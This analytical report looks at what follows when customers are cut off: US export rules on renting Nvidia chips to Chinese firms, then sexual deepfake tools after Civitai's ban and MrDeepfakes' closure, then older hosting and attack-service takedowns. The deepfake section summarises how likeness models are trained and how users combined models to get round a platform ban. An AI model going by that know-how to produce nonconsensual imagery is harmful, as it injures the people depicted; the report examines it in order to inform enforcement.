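In 2022 the United States began barring sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China. Many Chinese companies then rented the same chips in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and other countries. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule requiring a licence for much of this business.

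These restrictions depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so they apply without proof of misuse. A Chinese firm that wants to train a weather model needs the same licence as one that wants to design missiles, though officials can decide the two applications differently. The computing that moved abroad was probably mostly ordinary commercial work, unlike the fraud and hacking for which developers ban accounts. US officials worry that this computing strengthens China's military and its AI developers, some of which they also accuse of distilling American models.

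BIS had earlier tried a test based on use. In May 2025 it told suppliers to treat the training of AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A cloud company that cannot see what its customers run would struggle to apply that test, but it has a better chance of finding out where a customer's parent company is based.

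### From buying chips to renting them

As the US tightened its controls, demand for the restricted chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 8.5% in fiscal 2024 to about 18% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*.

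These figures are consistent with Chinese firms moving their computing abroad, but they do not prove it. Nvidia records revenue by the customer's billing location, and most goods billed to Singapore are shipped to other countries. Nvidia says most of these shipments do not go to China. Microsoft and Oracle were also investing in Malaysian data centres at the time, so some of the growth was unrelated to Chinese customers. Import records show where chips arrived, but not whether a Malaysian bank uses them, a Chinese company rents them or a smuggler later ships them to China.

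Chinese companies were already the largest group of customers for data centres in markets such as South-East Asia, according to Financial Times reporting carried in World Journal's *Nvidia突祭限制令 要求資料中心客戶的中國業務「不得過半」*. They used the rented chips for demanding work, including training AI models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to lease advanced computing from Aolani, a Singapore cloud company.

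Some Chinese groups apparently bought chips abroad instead of renting them. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. A year later Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote on social media that this had let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a licence, "very likely at scale", Reuters reported. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, even if its subsidiary operates elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). But BIS did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had, so subsidiaries that had bought early kept their computing power.

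### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, bought nearly $5 billion of Nvidia chips and other hardware in three years. Nearly $2 billion of the chips went into data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China over the internet, according to New York Times findings summarised in International Business Times' *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*. Experts quoted there considered renting out chips remotely in this way legal at the time. American and Singaporean authorities have instead been investigating whether Megaspeed broke the law in buying hardware or helped send restricted chips to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

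Megaspeed's ownership records did not reliably show who ran it. The Los Angeles Times article *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) traces the company to the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 all its shares passed to a British Virgin Islands company named after Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. By that November the records no longer listed her as a director, and her shares belonged to a Singaporean businessman's company. The register therefore showed a Singaporean owner in 2024, when Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold to almost $3 billion. Yet Singapore's government has identified Huang as chief executive, chairperson and "one of its key controllers" during its 2025 investigation. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

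BIS officials verified a shipment at Megaspeed in June 2025, with Alice Huang present, according to The Standard's *Singapore says US offered limited help in its probe*. An inspection like this can confirm that the chips are where the buyer said they would be, but not who is using them from another country.

Singapore found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, though it said she had knowingly given police inaccurate information. Its investigation of Megaspeed and six people continues. Singapore also complained that the US had given it limited help in getting Super Micro, a US server maker it had been looking into, to cooperate. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro with helping to smuggle billions of dollars of AI chips to China. Singapore has not said whether its inquiries into Megaspeed and Super Micro are connected.

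Megaspeed became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of spying for China. The Justice Department has reached no conclusion about that suspicion, and Beijing rejects it. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributed the remote-access rule to the controversy, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The scandal may explain the rule's timing, but part of the policy was older, since officials had drafted limits on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*.

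### Nvidia's limits on its own customers

Before the rule came out, Nvidia had reportedly begun to vet its Asian buyers more strictly, under pressure from Washington. Nair's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* describes staff visiting data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing the people who use the chips. More than half of Nvidia's previous Asian customers, particularly GPU clouds, failed the first review and lost their place on a list of approved buyers. They can reapply after making changes. Because Nvidia stops new supply before the buyer fixes the problem, a dishonest buyer gets no last chance to stock up.

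The list seems to have changed how the displacement happens. More Chinese companies turned to renting chips abroad as fewer smuggled chips reached China, according to Financial Times reporting in World Journal.

Since the summer of 2026, Nvidia's sales staff have reportedly told cloud customers that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. The instruction was spoken, applies worldwide and covers only new contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* describes the 51% as a share of revenue, while CNBC describes it as a share of GPUs. The Information calls the instruction non-binding guidance, according to World Journal's *Nvidia被指要夥伴「去中化」 中企客戶比重不能逾半*.

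Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the 51% limit. In a statement to the news agency AFP, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, it praised a US policy of encouraging cloud providers "to win business everywhere they can", which does not seem to explain the limit. It did not immediately comment to Reuters on the approved-buyer list. The measures it has announced publicly are the chip verification and site checks of 30 November.

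A percentage limit is also a weak cap on how much computing Chinese firms can rent. Suppose a cloud company rents 8,000 of its 10,000 GPUs to Chinese firms. It could comply by moving about 3,100 of those GPUs to other tenants. It could also keep every Chinese customer and add about 6,330 GPUs for everyone else, which would leave Chinese firms with as much computing as before and increase Nvidia's sales. Such growth would be difficult in practice, since a Singapore cloud company told the Financial Times that non-Chinese customers outside the United States were hard to find.

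### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released its rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is interim final, so it applies while BIS takes public comments. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

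The central requirement is that suppliers get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. Restricted companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

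BIS measures the amount in total processing performance, or TPP. For one chip, TPP is twice the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion such steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can give restricted companies the use of up to 757 H100s without triggering the requirement. The newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so 223 of them would trigger it. National Law Review notes that the threshold is less than half the amount that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy in a year without a licence.

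Suppose a GPU cloud in Japan orders B300s and plans to rent 200 of them to a Chinese company's Tokyo subsidiary. Those 200 chips total 10.8 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the cloud also rents the subsidiary 100 B300s in South Korea, and the two sites share the subsidiary's workload, they count as linked data centres, because a digital link is enough even between countries. The total is then 16.2 million TPP, which is above the threshold, so the seller needs a licence.

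The seller must obtain information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether restricted companies own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. BIS wants to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to hide a Chinese parent. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the seller must treat that as a warning sign. Unless the seller resolves the doubt, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Without that presumption, sellers would have a reason not to ask.

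The rule also covers later changes and indirect customers. If the Japanese cloud bought its chips for local universities and later rented 300 B300s to the subsidiary, the cloud would need a licence, even if another company had imported the chips. A customer from an unrestricted country can trigger the requirement by training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to it. The rule excludes computing used only to rank or recommend commercial products and content, as online shops and social media apps do, provided the supplier reports it to BIS.

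A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports each month. So a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers still needs a licence for new chips, while an American competitor in Malaysia may not. The exemption does not cover the limit on serving restricted companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

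### Ninety days to obtain a licence

Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The law sets this remediation period for every operator, whereas cloud providers can often skip the cure periods in their own contracts. No provider has to accuse a customer of anything for the period to apply.

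The restricted customer cannot fix the problem by changing its behaviour, because the restriction depends on where its parent has its headquarters. The operator has to obtain the licence or cut the customer's computing below the threshold. It must hold the licence by the deadline, so it may apply in the first week and still be late if BIS is slow. A cloud executive complained to the Financial Times that the rule had come without guidance and that nobody knew how to apply, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*. WilmerHale points out that BIS has not identified which prohibition the licence would lift.

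Applying for a licence may also be risky. BIS now interprets a 2023 control as having already required a licence when a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it encourages anyone who broke that control to report themselves. An operator whose main tenant is Chinese could therefore reveal a past violation by asking permission to continue, even if it had relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud services. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends talking to a lawyer first.

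A Chinese developer renting 10,000 H100s and using them at 40% of their peak could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in the 90 days before the deadline, enough to train a large model, and then copy the finished model home. The argument for allowing this is that the harm from another quarter of rented computing builds up slowly and may be nil for many tenants, whereas an overnight ban could have bankrupted data centres and interrupted service to their other customers. Ninety days would be far too long to let a cyberattack continue.

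Operators will need the power to act on what they learn. Katten advises them to write contracts that ban use by restricted companies and resale to those companies, and that reserve the operator's rights to audit, suspend and terminate.

### Two earlier plans

Proposals to make cloud companies check their customers for this purpose predate the rule. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require such checks on customers using enough computing to build the most capable models. They argued that cloud access allows finer control than chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and withdraw it at any time. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule, which it never enacted.

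| | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Proposed rule, January 2024 | Rule in force since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check | Compute providers | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Sellers of chips and servers, through the foreign data centres they supply |
| Customers of concern | Developers of the most capable models | All foreign customers | Companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, restricted countries |
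| Threshold | Set with industry and revised as AI advances | None for identity checks; reports on very large training runs | 12 million TPP |
| Main consequence | Records and reports on high-risk customers | Records and reports, with a power to restrict some foreign accounts | No supply above the threshold without a licence |
| Data centres in the US | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The current rule reaches much smaller customers than the reporting duty in the 2024 proposal would have. The executive order behind that proposal set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations for a single training run, and 758 H100s running at 40% of peak would take more than ten years to reach it. But the 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of data centres inside the United States and collected identities even where nobody needed a licence, so the two would have complemented each other fairly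 well.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to access through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it will lapse unless the Senate also passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told colleagues that existing controls on physical exports did not cover remote access, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

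### The first weeks

The earliest reported effects came from chip sellers rather than licensing decisions. Companies that sell Nvidia's chips have told GPU clouds that they will get no more if they rent any capacity to Chinese firms, as Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, citing CNBC. The rule itself allows rentals below 12 million TPP and makes licences available for larger ones. But a seller could break the law if it misjudges who its customers rent to, so a total ban is safer for it, even if it loses some sales. Such a ban also cuts off small Chinese tenants whom the government had chosen to leave alone. Nvidia and BIS did not immediately respond to CNBC, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity*.

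Nvidia has also reportedly told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Reuters' *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* adds that nobody yet knows whether the halt is temporary. The halt also affects buyers with no Chinese customers, just as suspending a reseller affects users who broke no rules.

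Some sellers appear to be looking for new buyers for GPUs meant for data centres serving Chinese tenants. Bankers have reportedly stopped issuing about $500 million of credit to the Aolani project, and ByteDance may abandon it. The rental price of B300s fell by about 7% in a month as Asian clouds offered their machines to American customers, according to Leon, in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. Chinese tenants leaving could explain the fall, but a month's figures would include days before the rule, and investors were already doubting the AI boom.

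### Reading the price gap

In October 2026 a rack of B300 chips sold for about $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. $600,000 seems very low for a full rack of 72 chips, so the reported prices may be for a single server, but the comparison holds either way. The sale came before the rule, so the higher price in China reflects the ban on direct exports and Nvidia's tighter vetting.

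A rack sells in China for $2.2 million more than the roughly $600,000 it costs elsewhere, which means that something is stopping sellers from moving more racks there. If the only added expense were air freight from Singapore to Shanghai, they would keep shipping racks until the Chinese price fell to little more than $600,000. Part of the gap presumably pays middlemen and compensates them for the risk of arrest, and part reflects how few racks get through. A smuggler who paid $600,000 a rack and sold at the Chinese price could lose three of every four racks and still make a profit. Since profits that large have not attracted enough smugglers to close the gap, either the racks are hard to obtain in the first place or the threat of prison deters people.

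Smuggling therefore replaced only part of the lost supply, and at a high price. A company with a fixed budget would get about 21% as many chips in China as it would abroad. Some buyers still paid the higher price, so the ban did not stop the trade.

The price is much weaker evidence about renting. A Chinese firm that could rent in Malaysia at close to the international rate did not need a $2.8 million rack, unless it wanted to keep its data in China or feared that a foreign provider might cut it off. Before November, switching to rented chips probably cost little, while switching to smuggled ones cost a lot. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from renting. If it works and those firms buy smuggled chips instead, the price in China should rise further. The October figure also comes from one person with direct knowledge of deals, and a single sale cannot show how many racks were sold.

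### Where the tenants could go next

By early December the rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, too short a time to trace where customers moved. They have several other ways to get computing power, and some Chinese companies were already using them before November.

Smuggling is the most obvious alternative to renting. Tom's Hardware notes that investigators recently found Nvidia hardware in the data centres of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Nvidia's vetting had pushed companies from smuggled chips to rented ones, and closing the rental market could push some of them back to smuggling. Location checks would make smuggling harder, but only for chips that run the checking software.

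Chinese firms that lose access to rented Nvidia chips may also switch to Chinese-made ones, which Beijing was already promoting. In November 2025 it told data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips, and ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). Any rise in sales of Chinese chips in 2027 will therefore be hard to attribute to the US rule. But China's leading AI developers still depend heavily on Nvidia, especially for the early stages of training, and another part of the same rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad. Companies can still try to buy weaker Nvidia chips lawfully, because the US has considered some sales to China case by case since January 2026 under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing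 Commodities* (2026).

The rule also leaves a gap for data centres in the United States. It covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Texas has not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not reach computing rented from American facilities. ByteDance had earlier rented Nvidia chips from Oracle under rules that allowed Chinese firms to use them in the US, and Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly discussed setting up data centres there. TweakTown's *Loophole* attributes these accounts to The Information's anonymous sources. It adds that two small American clouds refused such business because it seemed to go "against the spirit" of the restrictions. Many providers would probably be even warier now. For the US government, this might be the least bad kind of displacement, because American courts and investigators can reach the provider's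 records and Congress could end the arrangement.

A Chinese company could also spread its work over unlinked data centres, each below the threshold. It would need at least 14 data centres to replace 10,000 H100s. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data, and sites that pooled their work could count as linked anyway. Answering users' requests would be much easier, because separate machines can handle them independently. The sellers' refusal to supply anyone with Chinese tenants may do more to prevent this than the threshold does.

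### Objections to the rule

Nvidia and the data centre industry stand to lose sales. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though that includes some sales to Taiwan and China and much business that the rule will not affect. Malaysia and Indonesia have attracted billions of dollars of investment, partly because of Chinese demand. Chinese experts quoted in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, also predicted lost sales for American companies. They have an obvious motive to say so, but the frozen shipments and the stalled credit for Aolani support their prediction. China's government has threatened countermeasures, and a US-China trade truce is due to expire in January, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

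BIS may have exceeded its legal powers. WilmerHale observes that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, and then issued the rule without the Act. The parts that restrict chip shipments look safest, since they resemble controls that BIS has long applied. The requirement that a foreign company get a licence to keep providing a service with chips it already owns is easier to challenge. Even a successful lawsuit might not restore the rentals soon, because data centres would still need to buy chips the next year and suppliers could refuse to sell to them.

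The objection most relevant to displacement is that the rule will strengthen China's own chip industry. Jensen Huang has long argued that Nvidia should keep selling to Chinese companies so that they continue to rely on American technology. Nvidia profits from that reliance, but a Chinese developer that rewrites its software for Huawei's chips may indeed not return to Nvidia if the rules loosen. The October price, almost five times the international one, suggests that Chinese chips were not yet good or plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's. A price that high also gives Chinese manufacturers a reason to produce a substitute. If developers moved their work from rented chips in Malaysia to Huawei chips in Chinese data centres, American investigators would also lose the billing records and an operator who can switch the chips off.

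## Sexual deepfake tools after their hosts drop them

Sexual deepfakes are fake images or videos that show real people naked or in sexual acts, usually without their consent. Making them takes far less computing power than the Chinese companies rented in Malaysia, so a person who loses one supplier can often switch to another or use a home computer. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people, and MrDeepfakes, the largest site for sexual deepfakes, closed after reportedly losing a service provider. Much of the two sites' material disappeared from public view, but in the following months people posted more sexual deepfakes on other sites.

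### The tools and their suppliers

One way to make a deepfake is to take a free image model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and add a small file that lets it reproduce one person's likeness. The file is usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra numbers trained without changing the original model. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that making a LoRA can take as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end gaming computer may have.

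Using a "nudify" site requires no such skill. The customer uploads a photograph and the site returns a version that shows the person naked, sometimes for $1 or less. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies online abuse and extremism, identified 181 sites that turn uploaded photographs into sexual images and together drew about 40 million visitors a month.

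Sexual deepfake sites depend on several companies. A registrar supplies the web address, a host runs the site, and a delivery network such as Cloudflare sends the pages to visitors. Payment companies collect the money, and Google's sign-in service lets customers log in without creating a new account. Any of these companies can stop serving a site while the others continue.

### Civitai and Hugging Face

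At the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times, according to Hawkins and colleagues. At least one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Civitai allowed models of real people but banned sexual images of them. Users got around the ban by downloading a model of a person and another of a sex act, then combining them on their own machines.

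In early May 2025 Civitai tightened its rules to satisfy its payment company, which cut it off anyway on 20 May. Three days later Civitai announced a ban on all models of real people, saying other payment companies required this before they would continue talks. It also cited new laws, including the US Take It Down Act, which makes publishing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that uploaders would keep access to their files for "a short period of time".

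Users had started copying the models when Civitai first mentioned the pressure, but Civitai blocked many of the models sooner than they expected. One user complained of being unable to save "many thousands". By July, more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Researchers at the University of Zurich had found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models, so the known copies were roughly a tenth of the total.

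More than a tenth of the misuse may have survived. Some people kept private copies, and if they saved the most popular models first, they would have preserved much of what people used. The 100 most popular models, about 0.3% of those the Oxford researchers counted, accounted for nearly 10% of downloads. The missing models are also quick to replace. At 15 minutes each, remaking 45,000 would take 11,250 hours on one graphics card, or less than five days on 100 cards, plus the time to collect photographs.

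The models became harder to find. Anyone could search Civitai for a celebrity by name, but the copies on Hugging Face had names like "Test model", and users had to find them through a separate website that matched each old Civitai page to its new address. Uploaders lost little income, since all the celebrity models together had earned only about $1,500 in tips.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and nobody seems to have reported that it later removed the copies. It could have found them fairly easily by comparing the digital fingerprints of its own files with those of the deleted models. The copiers' website identified each model by this fingerprint, which is calculated from the file's contents and stays the same when somebody renames the file.

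Hugging Face's rules may already have covered deepfake models. Hawkins and colleagues quote a policy against content published without the consent of the people it represents, while 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people. Hugging Face had not previously been the main host for these models. In their sample of Stable Diffusion and Flux models, Hawkins and colleagues found 197 deepfake models there and 1,884 on Civitai. After May 2025, however, Hugging Face was clearly the more permissive of the two.

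Hugging Face still seemed to check little in June 2026, when the non-profit AI Forensics tested popular image-editing tools on Spaces, the company's service for running models online. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* says that seven of the top nine tools undressed a woman in an AI-generated test photograph, and that only 3% of the Spaces AI Forensics audited checked their output. These tools need one photograph and no special model of the victim, so losing Civitai's collection probably mattered less by then.

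Payment companies could at least make it harder to move to a direct competitor, because they can press every site that needs to take cards, while a host can only drop customers from its own service. In July 2025 Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, "temporarily" restricted models of real celebrities because of similar pressure, according to *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025).

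### Where MrDeepfakes' users went

MrDeepfakes opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. At its peak it held 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views, and customers paid up to $1,500 for a custom video, according to *Largest deepfake porn site shuts down forever* (2025).

NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reports that in early May 2025 the site's operators replaced it with a notice that "a critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that lost data made it impossible to continue. The notice did not name the provider. The operators had other reasons to close. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and the investigative group Bellingcat linked a Canadian pharmacist to the site in the week it closed. If the notice was truthful, the lost data may have mattered more than the provider's withdrawal, because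 a site with a good backup can usually find another host.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured posting on 4chan, a largely unmoderated message board, and on two pornography sites they did not name. They estimated how much people would have posted if the House had not passed the Act and MrDeepfakes had stayed open. For each deepfake section, they built a weighted average of posting in other pornographic sections on the same site, choosing weights so that the average closely followed the deepfake section before 28 April. They then compared the two over the next 23 weeks. As a check, they repeated the calculation for the other sections to see whether those had diverged from their own averages by as much.

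| Section | Weekly posts compared with the estimate | Rank in the check | How the site treats removal requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more | 1st of 27 | Apparently ignores them |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more | 1st of 51 | Generally complies |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more | 23rd of 43 | Generally complies |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 | Generally complies |
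| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 | Accepts them, but posts often vanish first |

The three first-place results are unlikely to be chance, though the 4chan result is weaker because there were only ten sections to compare. They show that sexual deepfakes did not become rarer on these sites. They are less convincing evidence that MrDeepfakes' users moved there, because the increases are too large. MrDeepfakes had about 48,700 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that number. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier by 2025, most of the new posts must have had another cause.

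The closure of MrDeepfakes is also a poor fit for the timing and subjects of the posts. Posting on Website A began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. MrDeepfakes was known mainly for deepfakes of celebrities, whereas 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

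Better AI tools could explain much of the growth, since they would increase posting in the deepfake sections without affecting the ordinary pornography used for comparison. Civitai's ban came in the same month as the closure, so some people who could no longer download a model may have asked strangers for images instead. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say they cannot separate the effect of the closure from that of the Act, and also mention a British deadline in March for online safety checks.

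They counted posts and contributors rather than viewers, so it is unknown how much of MrDeepfakes' audience found a new site. Its sellers probably lost income, at least for a while, because people on 4chan often make deepfakes for strangers for free, though ISD found that some creators there advertise paid work. The closure helped victims somewhat by removing the videos from a site where people had viewed them more than a billion times. But a victim whose images reappear on Website A has little hope of getting them removed.

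### The large companies behind nudify sites

In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudify sites. Lakatos and Mantzarlis report in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let customers sign in through Google. Some of the sites took card payments through PayPal or the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, directly or through an intermediary.

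In *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*, its Online Journalism Awards entry, Indicator says that companies typically move quickly to remove the ads, apps and other nudify content it reports to them. But they seem to remove mainly what they are shown. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that Meta ran at least 9,156 more nudify ads between 10 September and early December 2025. Of ten leading nudify sites checked that December, five still used Cloudflare and six still offered Google sign-in.

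There is no public count of how many of the 85 sites lost a supplier or came back after losing one, but traffic gives a rough idea of the overall effect. The ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of them, Clothoff, had 1.98 million, more than twice its earlier monthly average, so visits to the other nine probably fell by around 7%. Some sites may therefore have lost customers to Clothoff while the trade as a whole held steady.

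Nudify sites used a similar mix of suppliers in 2026. ISD found that 104 of the 181 sites it studied routed traffic through Cloudflare, 28 were hosted by Vercel, and 65 had addresses registered through Namecheap. According to ISD, there is no indication that these companies know how the sites use their services, though Indicator had publicly named Cloudflare eight months earlier. Since so many nudify sites still use mainstream suppliers, few have needed to look for a host that monitors its customers less closely.

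Sites that lose one address can often switch to another. Among 28 busy sites, ISD found at least 12 groups of addresses that appeared to share an operator. In *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane describes 20 Facebook pages advertising ten slightly different addresses, all leading to identical websites. Most of the sites run on standard software that an operator can quickly install with a new host.

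Payment is harder to replace. Some sites display a familiar card checkout but convert the payment to cryptocurrency. One site with over a million visitors a month recruits "dealers", who collect customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo and pass it on. It advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for this work. Such arrangements presumably reduce a site's income and put off some customers, but they let it keep selling.

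A site that loses its advertisements or app listings mainly loses new customers. In March 2026, ISD easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and by June the same searches no longer returned them. But about half the visits to the ten busiest nudify websites came from people who went directly to the address, and less than 3% came from display ads.

Court action has closed some sites, at least locally. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. By February 2026, 11 of the sites had shut down "at least in California", according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). A site that blocks only Californians can still serve people elsewhere, as well as Californians who disguise their location.

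### Whether these services should get time to change

A nudify site exists only for abuse, so a host should suspend it without a remediation period. The operator could ask customers to confirm that the person in the photograph consented, but could not verify their answers. A host can usually recognise such a site from its public pages, without opening private data, so a mistaken suspension is unlikely and would harm few blameless users.

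Before suspending an operator, the host should save its account and payment records, because the operator may be hard to identify otherwise. The owners of 80% of the web addresses in ISD's sample use privacy services to conceal their identities, and one of the busiest sites is registered in both England and Belize and has terms governed by Estonian law. The host should then suspend all the operator's addresses together and alert the registrar and payment companies, because the operator can replace one supplier at a time if they act weeks apart.

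Ordinary image editors are a harder case because many of their users may be abusing a tool that its developer built for something else. AI Forensics put its own editing tool on Hugging Face, with no label suggesting adult use, and recorded requests without producing any images. The tool received 1,081 requests in a week. About 73% were sexual, and about 50 of those (6.7%) targeted a minor. At that rate, a working tool would receive about 100 sexual requests targeting minors if its developer had two weeks to fix it. The host should therefore switch off editing of photographs of people immediately, then give the developer time to build and test a filter.

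Civitai's payment company gave it some time to change. Civitai had a legitimate business to protect, and it banned the models after losing card payments. It also gave its uploaders some time, but they and their followers had no reason to change anything, so they used it to make copies. Civitai could have blocked all downloads before announcing the ban, then returned files to uploaders who could show a lawful use. Satire might have been one such use, since two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin.

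## What measured cutoffs of other internet services show

Most of what outsiders know about where AI customers go after a cutoff comes from press reports, anonymous sources and the providers themselves. Hardly anyone has counted misuse before and after such a cutoff, apart from the study of posting after MrDeepfakes closed. Researchers have made these counts for older internet services, because they can count spam, attacks and forum posts without help from the company that made the cutoff. In nearly every case, misuse fell sharply and then recovered after two days to several months.

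| Cutoff | What researchers counted | Fall | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, a hosting company, 2008 | Spam | 60–70% | About four months |
| 3FN, a hosting company, 2009 | Spam | 30% | Less than a month |
| Real Host, a hosting company, 2009 | Spam | 30% | Two days |
| Advertising section for attack services, 2016 | Denial-of-service attacks | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Attack services, December 2018 | Denial-of-service attacks | 32% | 6 to 10 weeks |
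| Attack services, December 2022 | Denial-of-service attacks | 20–40% | Six weeks at most |
| Attack services, May 2023 | Denial-of-service attacks | None clear | Does not arise |
| Kiwi Farms, a forum, 2022 | Posts, users and visits | About half | At least four months |

### McColo and the hosts that followed

McColo, a Californian company, rented servers to the operators of six large botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam on command. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75% of the world's spam to botnets controlled from McColo's servers. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that complaints to McColo achieved little. The two companies that connected McColo to the internet both disconnected it on 11 November 2008, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation.

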